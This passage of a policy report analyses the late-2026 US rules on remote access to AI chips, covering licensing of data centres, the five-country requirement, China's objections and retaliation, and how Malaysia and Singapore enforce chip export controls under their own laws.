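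Data centres that already provided a "significant" volume of computing power to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying within that time is not enough. BIS threatens those that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define a significant volume for this purpose, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. More fundamentally, WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the existing prohibition these licences would lift.

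BIS will decide licence applications case by case. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that BIS expects about 100 more applications a year and has not stated what factors it will weigh. An operator negotiating a five-year contract with a Chinese tenant therefore cannot easily predict whether it will get a licence.

### Recommender systems and data centres in America

Suppliers need no data-centre licence if the covered companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products in an online shop or chooses the next video in a feed. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. BIS reasons that recommender systems pose less of a threat to national security.

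The exemption protects a large commercial use of AI chips, but it is hard to police. An H100 that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night, and an inspector visiting the building could not tell the difference without examining the jobs the customer runs. The word "exclusively" makes the legal test strict, but BIS still depends on reports from companies that have a reason to keep the customer.

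Chinese companies can also still rent chips in the United States, because the new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers in foreign countries, not to chips that stay in the country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. As the rule stands, a Chinese company may find it easier to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia than in Malaysia. The difference makes some sense for enforcement, because American officials can obtain an American operator's records by court order, but the company can still train its model in Virginia.

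### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to a destination or user that isn't permitted. BIS decides licence applications case by case. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the group after consulting other senior officials, and the rule provides for penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

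Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence under this part of the rule. Instead, their suppliers must report each month who received the chips, where they went, how many there were and how powerful they were. If an American cloud company and a Singaporean telecoms company each order 5,000 B200s for neighbouring sites in Singapore, only the Singaporean order needs BIS's approval. The exception gives American firms a commercial advantage, but it also keeps the chips with companies that American courts can punish.

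The American company still has to monitor who rents its computing power. If it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies from its Singapore site, the data-centre control applies to it as it would to a local operator.

BIS presumes approval for chips going to Kazakhstan unless the recipient has a covered parent, but it applies no such presumption to Singapore. The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with a presumption of approval and an exception for transactions that involve only companies BIS has cleared in advance.

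The rules also affect chip designers in third states. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips, and BIS has reduced the ways to show otherwise. They need a licence to deliver chips in the strongest class if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, because that status is limited to designers from Taiwan and groups of close US partners that do not include Israel. An Israeli company that is not yet approved may therefore have to wait for a licence before its Taiwanese foundry can deliver.

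### Proving what a supplier knew

The data-centre control depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A supplier therefore cannot defend itself by avoiding the question. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including checks on who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

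This presumption works best while the data centre's operator wants more chips, because a distributor can hold back the next 2,000 B200s until the operator produces its customer records. An operator that already has all the chips it needs faces no such pressure from its supplier, and it can falsify the records it does hand over. If those records show that the tenant is a Singaporean company with a Singaporean director, the distributor may not know that the director takes instructions from Shenzhen.

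Suppose BIS suspects that a Malaysian operator has rented 3,000 H100s to that company. To prove a violation, it has to show how many chips the tenant could use, who owned or controlled the tenant, and what the operator knew. The contracts, bank transfers and server logs are in Malaysia, Singapore and China. For a criminal conviction, American prosecutors must also prove that the violation was wilful and get the defendant into an American court.

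BIS needs much less evidence to put the operator on the Entity List. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* mentions fines, criminal charges and blacklisting. Of the three, blacklisting is the easiest to use against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. It cuts the operator off from future American technology, and possibly from repairs and software updates, but the chips the operator already has keep running.

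### What the 2023 rule meant

BIS also declared in November 2026 that some of this renting had been illegal for three years. The 2023 headquarters test applies to chips "for an entity" with a covered headquarters or parent. BIS now says this phrase always included chips in someone else's data centre if a covered company bought them, directly or indirectly, or was their "exclusive or primary" remote user. A primary user is one that uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves.

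This older test can catch a data centre that the new one misses. If an operator rents all of its 500 H100s to a Chinese company, that company is the exclusive user but gets only about 7.9 million TPP. The reverse is true if an operator rents 3,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies, which then use only 30% of its computing power but have access to about 47.5 million TPP.

According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. National Law Review objects that companies that relied on the apparent state of the law have now learned that they were violating it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final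 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about earlier data centres "significant but contestable".

Congress had also been acting as though existing law did not cover remote access. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told his colleagues that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale adds that BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

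BIS has a reasonable reply to part of this. The 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned providing computing power as a service, while the headquarters test concerns shipping hardware. If a Chinese company pays a Malaysian firm to buy 1,000 H100s and reserves them all for itself, it is natural to say the shipment is for the Chinese company. An agency can also support a bill confirming its powers without conceding that it lacks them.

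The argument is weaker for an operator that bought chips for the general market and later found that one Chinese tenant was using 60% of them. BIS published no 50% test in 2023 from which the operator could have known when to apply for a licence. The argument is also weaker for the new rule where it covers chips already installed. Requiring a licence for a new shipment to a data centre resembles older controls on the use of exported goods, but requiring one to keep renting out chips already there comes close to regulating the service itself. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act clearly gives BIS the power to impose every part of the rule.

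### The objection to extraterritorial control

China rejects the rule. Its Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

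The legal objection to these rules is that they exceed a state's usual jurisdiction. A state normally regulates what happens on its own territory and what its own nationals do abroad. When a Malaysian company rents chips in Johor to a Chinese customer, neither party is American and nothing happens in the United States. The United States bases its claim on the origin of the chips and the technology used to make them, and critics reply that goods have no nationality.

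European governments made this argument in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop foreign companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. France ordered a local subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors anyway. A court in The Hague ordered an American-owned Dutch company to fulfil its contract, finding that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale. Reagan lifted the measures that November. A third state that wants to resist can therefore force a company to break either local or American law.

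Washington responds that it is protecting existing restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from circumventing them through data centres in third countries. If a Chinese company may not buy an H100 because it could help train a model for military use, the same model would be just as dangerous if trained on an H100 in Johor. On this view, foreign companies that want American technology accept the conditions attached to it. This is persuasive for future sales, but a Malaysian operator that bought its chips in 2024 could not have known about conditions that BIS published in 2026.

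China, like the United States, has claimed control over goods made abroad when it supplies something essential to them, and each government objects when the other does this. In October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry announced that some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China suspended that rule as part of the truce in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

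Beijing held back at first after the November rule. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in products from chips to military equipment. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes Zhou Mi, a Commerce Ministry researcher, who said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options".

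## Why third states help or refuse

Washington needs help from Malaysian officials, whose government trades heavily with both the United States and China. That government has to weigh what it would lose by helping against what it expects to happen if it refuses.

### The terms of the bargain

A third state gains from helping the sender when

chance of penalty × loss + benefits offered > trade forgone + cost of enforcement and retaliation

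The loss is the damage that the sender's penalty would do. Trade forgone is the business with the target that the third state gives up. The last term covers its own inspectors and prosecutors, as well as anything the target does in response. Suppose the loss is 10, the benefits 0.5, the trade forgone 1 and the other costs 2, all in the same arbitrary unit. Helping then pays if

10 × chance of penalty + 0.5 > 3

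so the government must believe that the chance of a penalty is above 25%.

The sender and the target can both move this threshold. It falls to 15% if the sender either raises the third state's benefits to 1.5 or shares intelligence that cuts the third state's other costs from 2 to 1. It rises to 45% if the target threatens retaliation that raises those costs to 4. In theory, a bigger penalty also lowers the threshold, but severe penalties tend to hurt the sender's own companies, so the third state may conclude that the sender is bluffing.

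The condition also assumes that a state that helps faces no risk of the penalty. If it would still face a 20% chance, it gains from helping only if refusing would raise that chance above 45%. A sender that punishes states whether or not they help gives them little reason to help.

A government can also choose to help a little. Suppose refusing carries a 40% chance of a penalty, and full cooperation removes that chance and leaves the state 1.5 units better off than refusing. A few visible measures that cost only 0.5 units and cut the chance to 15% would leave it 2 units better off than refusing, even if the sender offers no benefits. Third states are therefore likely to introduce permit rules and make public promises well before they pay for regular inspections.

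### What CoCom offered neutral countries

Washington faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and, later, China. The committee met in Paris, made decisions unanimously and was not based on a treaty. Each member enforced the lists under its own law. By the end, CoCom's 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

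Neutral countries such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom, and Soviet buyers could try to obtain Western computers through them. In 1985 the US Congress made non-members eligible for the same licensing treatment as members if their export controls were comparable in practice to CoCom's. Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Sweden and Switzerland were among those that eventually obtained at least some of these benefits. Their companies got American technology with less delay, and their governments could describe the controls as protecting that supply. This was easier to reconcile with neutrality than joining an embargo.

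A neutral government could work out what CoCom required of it and what it would get in return. The neutral countries of Europe also traded far more with the West than with the Soviet bloc, so they gave up little trade by cooperating. Malaysia's position is much harder, because China, the country it would be helping to exclude, is its largest trading partner.

### The Emirati deal and Pax Silica

The United Arab Emirates' arrangement resembles CoCom's more than any other current arrangement does. In July 2026 BIS published a rule that A&O Shearman cite as "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". Unlike Malaysian buyers, Emirati buyers have a presumption of approval and an exception for pre-cleared companies.

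The UAE had offered a lot in return. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and give up Chinese investments. In a May 2025 deal with Washington, the UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to America's and to protect American technology against diversion. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. That November, the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for G42, with security and reporting conditions.

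Few third states can meet these terms. The UAE has enormous state investment funds, and its government can direct its few large technology companies, for example by telling G42 to drop a Chinese supplier. Malaysia has more than a hundred approved data-centre projects with many owners and customers, so its government would have to supervise them through general laws.

The United States makes a looser offer through Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members have signed a non-binding declaration to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026.

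Pax Silica members can hope for joint projects and investment, but joining has not guaranteed easier access to chips. The November 2026 rule tightened licensing for buyers in Singapore and chip designers in Israel even though both countries had joined. The UAE, another member, got better terms through its own negotiations. A government considering joining to get chip licences therefore has reason to ask for a separate written commitment.

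### Export controls in Malaysia's trade agreement

The Trump administration has also put export controls into trade agreements. Malaysia signed one on 26 October 2025, promising to open its market further and facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years, while Washington set its tariff on Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted some products.

Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls or step in to supply what American companies are barred from supplying. Malaysia would do this through its own regulatory process. For companies on the Entity List and US Treasury sanctions lists, it promises only to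 cooperate "with a view to" restricting its citizens' dealings with them.

The agreement obliges Malaysia to help but leaves any reward to American discretion. If Washington decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may" take that into account when it administers its export controls. Another article allows the United States to add tariffs for security reasons regardless of what Malaysia does.

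A separate clause, Article 5.1, requires Malaysia to respond when Washington notifies it of an import restriction on a third country that the US considers relevant to its security. Malaysia must then adopt a restriction with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), a defence of the deal by Malaysia's trade ministry, says that this does not oblige the country to follow US sanctions. It argues that the two governments would talk first and that Malaysia need act only on a shared concern. The clause does mention a shared concern but does not specify who decides whether Malaysia shares it.

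Malaysia has not ratified its trade agreement with the United States. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia its main reason to sign. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani then declared the agreement "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). A few days later, The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) called its legal status less clear, because Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington. The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reports that by July Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before a decision on ratification. An economist quoted in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* said the agreement was still unratified in late November.

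Both governments still use the agreement to make demands. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, this time over alleged excess factory capacity. Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods* adds that the rate could reach 25% if Washington finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Johari answered that Malaysia had been the first to sign and was entitled to the 19% ceiling it had been promised, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*.

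The American complaint concerns industrial policy and labour rules, so Washington cannot use it to penalise chip diversion directly. But Malaysia committed in the agreement to align with export controls, and American negotiators could count a poor record on chips against it. Malaysia's exports to the United States came to about RM233 billion in 2025, and a tariff difference of seven percentage points on all of them would amount to about RM16 billion a year in duties. The true figure would be lower, because the proposal exempts some products and importers would buy less.

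Ajay Srivastava of the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, sees little reason for governments to keep such bargains. He argues in Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026) that the court's ruling removed the advantage they had gained, and that Washington opens new investigations into countries whether or not they have signed. Helping therefore does not remove the danger. The proposed range of 18% to 25% partly weakens his argument, since it leaves Malaysia with something to gain from keeping its commitments.

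### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the US government could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require new licences for chips going there or lower their status in the American export-control system. The government could also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

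Lowering a country's export-control status could do the most damage to its wider economy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security sorts countries into groups that help determine which goods they can receive without a licence, so a downgrade could delay deliveries of machine tools, aircraft parts and laboratory equipment as well as AI chips. Import restrictions would be more visible, but they would also hurt American companies that package and test their chips in Malaysia. The Malaysian government therefore has good reason to think that the United States would try a narrower measure first.

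By early December 2026, reported penalties had fallen on companies. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* mentions the blacklisting of a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and of several affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. BIS could make such listings before the rule. The five-country licence requirement applies to whole countries, but BIS did not present it as punishment for tolerating evasion. There were no reports that the United States had downgraded a country or restricted its imports under this part of the rule.

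The licence requirement nonetheless gives BIS a way to reward and punish governments in small steps. Officials reviewing an application from one of the five countries consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable. A Malaysian telecoms company's chance of getting a licence for 5,000 B200s therefore depends partly on the record of Malaysia's customs service, which gives the company a reason to press its government for better enforcement. Mexico's legal exporters were in a similar position when CITES suspended their trade over illegal fishing.

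This pressure is limited because companies with an American parent are exempt. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says the country's largest cloud operators are mostly Western, so the companies with the most influence over the government may have the least to gain from improving its record with BIS. BIS also offers countries less than CoCom's partners were promised, since it takes a country's controls into account but can praise its progress and still refuse the licence.

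### Counter-pressure from China

China gives third states a reason to refuse. In April 2025 its Commerce Ministry warned countries negotiating tariffs with Washington that it would retaliate against any deal made at China's expense. A month after Malaysia signed its agreement with Washington, Chinese officials told their Malaysian counterparts that they had "grave concerns" about parts of it.

China can also put pressure on companies through its laws. Blocking rules from January 2021 let the Commerce Ministry forbid compliance with a foreign law that unjustifiably stops Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 bars anyone from carrying out or assisting a foreign government's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. The government can also list people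 and organisations under the law, then freeze their property in China, refuse them visas and prohibit transactions with them.

After BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export controls, China's Commerce Ministry replied in May 2025 that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, could be breaking Chinese law, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A Malaysian company could therefore face legal risk in the United States if it used the chips and in China if it refused them on American instructions.

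Suppose a Malaysian operator ends a Chinese customer's contract because it can't get a licence from BIS. If the operator also owns data centres in Shanghai, the customer can sue it there and try to collect from its Chinese assets. If it has no business in China, the customer would probably need a Malaysian court to enforce the judgment, and the contract may allow cancellation when export rules change. The Chinese laws are therefore a much greater threat to multinationals than to local operators. American blacklisting threatens any operator that uses Nvidia chips, local or multinational, because it depends on American suppliers.

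China's strongest means of pressure is its control of raw materials. On 9 October 2025 it announced wide new restrictions on rare earths, including the 0.1% rule for foreign goods made with them. Officials would also decide case by case whether to approve rare earths for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. A South Korean memory maker could have needed Beijing's permission for materials in its own factory, even though Seoul had not imposed the American controls.

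President Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on critical software. China's Commerce Ministry called its measures defensive and said they were not a ban because it would approve applications that met the requirements. *Китай закликає США відмовитися від тарифних погроз і повернутися до переговорів*, Головне в Україні's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says the ministry expected a "very limited" effect on supply chains.

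At a meeting in South Korea on 30 October, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce that suspended these measures for a year, along with the American Affiliates Rule and some tariffs. China's earlier controls on seven rare earths, from April 2025, stayed in force. The truce is now due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026), so both governments will soon have to decide whether to restore the measures they suspended.

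Countries that depend on Chinese materials have learned from this that siding with the United States can harm them economically, and that staying neutral may not protect them, because the 0.1% test applied to foreign companies whatever their governments' policies. This gives them a reason to look for other suppliers, which is part of what Pax Silica offers.

China retaliated more narrowly against the Netherlands that autumn. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips, citing serious management failings and a threat to Europe's supply. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. It denied acting on American instructions, although US officials had earlier told it that the company's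 Chinese chief executive was an obstacle to an exemption from American restrictions. The episode showed how quickly China could punish a third state for a decision, although the dispute didn't concern AI chips.

Beijing has been more careful with South-East Asia. After the November 2026 rule, it threatened countermeasures against Washington rather than the five countries that now need licences. It has practical reasons for restraint, since Chinese companies want to keep renting data centres in Malaysia, and punishing Malaysia for American rules could push its government closer to the United States.

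### Sovereignty, investment and neutrality

Malaysia has tried to satisfy Washington without formally taking its side. Johari says that anyone can buy an American chip for a data centre as long as they follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. On this view, compliance is a condition of sale that private buyers accept, and the state does not have to endorse the policy behind it. But this gives the United States less than it needs, because a buyer that has falsified its paperwork will not report itself.

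Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia could accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make there only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, as reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*. The November rule, however, mainly restricts the delivery of AI chips and their rental to Chinese companies. Anwar's position therefore does not show how much effort Malaysian officials would make to identify a Chinese tenant that an American rule excludes.

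Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the country approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports an estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the American restrictions could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the bank's worst case. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed. The loss would be about RM4 billion in an economy of roughly RM2 trillion, well below the possible cost of higher American tariffs. The estimate leaves out any Chinese retaliation.

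Chinese customers matter more to Malaysia's data-centre industry than to its economy as a whole. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The restrictions would affect only the part of that capacity that runs advanced AI chips. Even so, a policy that barely changes national growth could ruin operators that borrowed to build for Chinese tenants, and they will lobby against it.

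Neutrality is also a practical interest for Malaysia, where few politicians would willingly choose between the American and Chinese markets. The opposition member Wan Ahmad Fayhsal asked in parliament whether American sanctions on China would oblige Malaysia to sanction China too, though it is Malaysia's largest trading partner. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* puts trade with China at RM541.9 billion in 2025, or 17.7% of the country's total. According to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*, the previous trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, had defended the trade agreement with Washington as a response to "geopolitical reality".

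Sovereignty also matters in practice. Malaysia says it will review the alleged re-exports under its own law and on the available evidence, and Johari complains that he has seen no documents proving that data-centre tenants traded their chips. He has asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia chips, and told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Malaysia is partly responsible for this gap because it requires no licence to import AI chips, and critics can reasonably suspect that not knowing is convenient for a government that wants the investment.

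Singapore's complaint is harder to dismiss. Its authorities said in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. American investigators may withhold evidence to protect sources or a future trial, but this makes it harder for third states to do what Washington asks.

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, thinks many governments in the region are limited more by their regulators' capacity than by political will. He writes in Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* that Chinese companies often own subsidiaries through several layers of holding companies in places with little transparency, and that local regulators lack reliable ownership records. He thinks training and data would achieve more than further threats. He also notes that Malaysia moved faster than its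 neighbours when it began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. Malaysia faced a 25% American tariff at the time, and the economist Geoffrey Williams expected the permit rule to improve its chances of a lower one, according to The Exchange Asia's *Malaysia Mandates Strategic Trade Permit for US-Origin AI Chip Exports*.

Malaysia is also seeking a common position with its neighbours. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anwar has discussed the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister and wanted to raise them with Indonesia's president. Acting together would make each country harder to punish, because Washington would have to disrupt trade with much of South-East Asia. It could also make it cheaper to help Washington, because no government would lose business to its neighbours if they all turned away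 barred Chinese tenants. If Malaysia acted alone, those tenants could move to Thailand, and Malaysia would lose their business without reducing China's computing power.

### Licensed American sales to China

Washington wants other countries to help contain China but has allowed some chip sales there itself. H200 exports to China can be licensed, and the new data-centre control does not cover rentals inside the United States. A Malaysian operator could therefore lose a Chinese tenant because of American rules, and an American company could then sell or rent the same chips to that tenant.

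European governments made a similar complaint in the 1982 pipeline dispute, because American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Washington argued that buying grain used up Soviet foreign currency, while the pipeline would earn more of it. The Europeans thought Washington was protecting its own exporters at their expense.

American officials can defend the H200 sales more easily. Licensed chips are tested and their sales are capped, unlike smuggled servers, and the licensed sales do not include Nvidia's newer and stronger B200s or B300s. Officials can say they are asking third states to close an uncontrolled route while the United States keeps a limited and supervised one open.

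Licensed sales could even make it easier for third states to cooperate. If Chinese companies can buy enough H200s at home, they have less need to rent chips in Johor or pay smugglers, and Malaysia loses less trade by turning them away. In the worked example, cutting the trade forgone from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a penalty needed for cooperation from 25% to 20%. But if the sales also convince Malaysia that Washington is no longer serious about keeping chips from China, Malaysia may think the chance of a penalty is below 20%. Deliveries have been too uncertain to relieve much Chinese demand, so for now the licences give third states more of an argument against the controls than a reason to enforce them.

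## How third states enforce the controls

A government that helps the United States still has to act under its own law. Malaysian police cannot arrest a trader for breaking American export rules, and a Singaporean court will not try anyone for it. Officials in each country must find an offence in their own statutes that roughly covers the conduct the United States objects to, and how closely the offences match that conduct varies a lot.

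| | Legal basis | Who checks | Cases by early December 2026 | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Directive on AI chip exports, tied to weapons of mass destruction | Trade ministry and customs | Investigation of the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | Imports, rentals and most exports for ordinary commercial AI |
| Singapore | Fraud by false representation | Police and customs | Five people and six companies charged | Diversion in which nobody lies |
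| Taiwan | Its own list of strategic goods | Trade officials, customs and the sellers' own staff | Eight or nine people charged over 130 servers | Much of what happens after a lawful export |
| Thailand | Act on goods related to weapons of mass destruction | Commerce ministry | No known charges over the Bangkok firm in the American case | Probably most commercial AI use |

### Malaysia's permit rule

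Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, issued its directive on AI chips on 14 July 2025 under Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all clause that lets the ministry control goods that are not on the country's list of strategic items. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, anyone who plans to export advanced AI chips or move them through Malaysia must notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may be used for a "restricted activity". The ministry then decides whether the shipment can go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

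Malaysian officials took most of the directive's technical scope from the American rules, including the thresholds for total processing performance and performance density, and the exemption for weaker chips not meant for data centres. The ministry's press statement referred to American chips, but the directive covers chips of any origin.

The weakness is that the Malaysian directive defines a restricted activity narrowly, as helping to develop, make, store or spread weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealing with someone who does. A trader in Penang who wants to send 200 H100s to a Shenzhen company that runs a chatbot needs a licence under American law, and BIS would normally refuse it. Read literally, the directive does not require the trader even to notify the ministry, because a chatbot gives no reason to suspect a weapons programme. Ministers and newspapers often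 describe the measure as a permit requirement for all American AI chips leaving Malaysia, which is broader than the text.

The ministry could read the directive more broadly, because it also covers dealings with anyone involved in weapons work, and some large Chinese technology companies have military customers. But prosecutors would have to show that the trader knew or should have suspected that the buyer was involved in such work. Baker McKenzie leaves open how closely the ministry will examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI use.

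When the Malaysian ministry requires a permit, the applicant must attach the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. If BIS has refused a trader that licence, the trader cannot complete the application. Malaysia thus enforces the American decision without copying the American ban into its own law.

### What Malaysia does not yet know

Malaysia's permit rule applies only when chips leave the country. To find out whether chips are still there, officials need to know who imported them and where they went, but Malaysia has not required companies to report either.

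Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also wanted to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies use it. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 have started operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

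Johari later told The Star that the disclosure duty will cover only chips under American control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. His ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, while BIS's deadline for existing Chinese rentals falls on 17 February. Operators will therefore probably have to answer to US authorities about their Chinese customers before Malaysian law requires them to disclose those customers to the Malaysian government.

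In a colocation data centre, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says such operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements stop many other operators from naming their clients. He suggests a secure channel through which operators could report to the authorities in confidence.

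Electricity records would help only a little. If a site imported 5,000 chips but uses almost no power, officials would have good reason to visit it. But the technology site Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, says it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone. Tom's Hardware also noted that Johari did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an operator could sell 500 H100s and replace them with cheaper chips, and the number of chips on site would still match the records.

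For now Nvidia collects information that the Malaysian government does not. It asks its cloud partners for some details about their customers and tells them to limit Chinese business to 49%, although reports differ on whether the cap covers all business or only new business. The cap is far looser than BIS's new rule. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's cap, but only 757 under BIS's rule unless it has a licence.

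### Why Singapore charges fraud

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In a 2025 advisory, it told businesses that it "does not condone" using a connection with Singapore to evade such controls (WilmerHale, *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*, 2025). Evading them is not itself an offence in Singapore, so prosecutors have turned to fraud by false representation under Section 424B of the Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

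A Singapore company might tell Dell that it will use 100 servers itself when it has already agreed to resell them. If it made that false claim dishonestly to get the servers, it may have committed a crime in Singapore, wherever the servers end up and even if they contain no controlled chips. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that the servers went to China. This matters because, as Singapore's home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said in his ministry's *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

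The fraud charge also suits a country where customers buy many chips but few are delivered. Customers in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year it reported in February 2025, but the government said that only about 1% of the company's chips were delivered there, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Johor, but an employee in Singapore who makes a false statement to order it may still be committing an offence.

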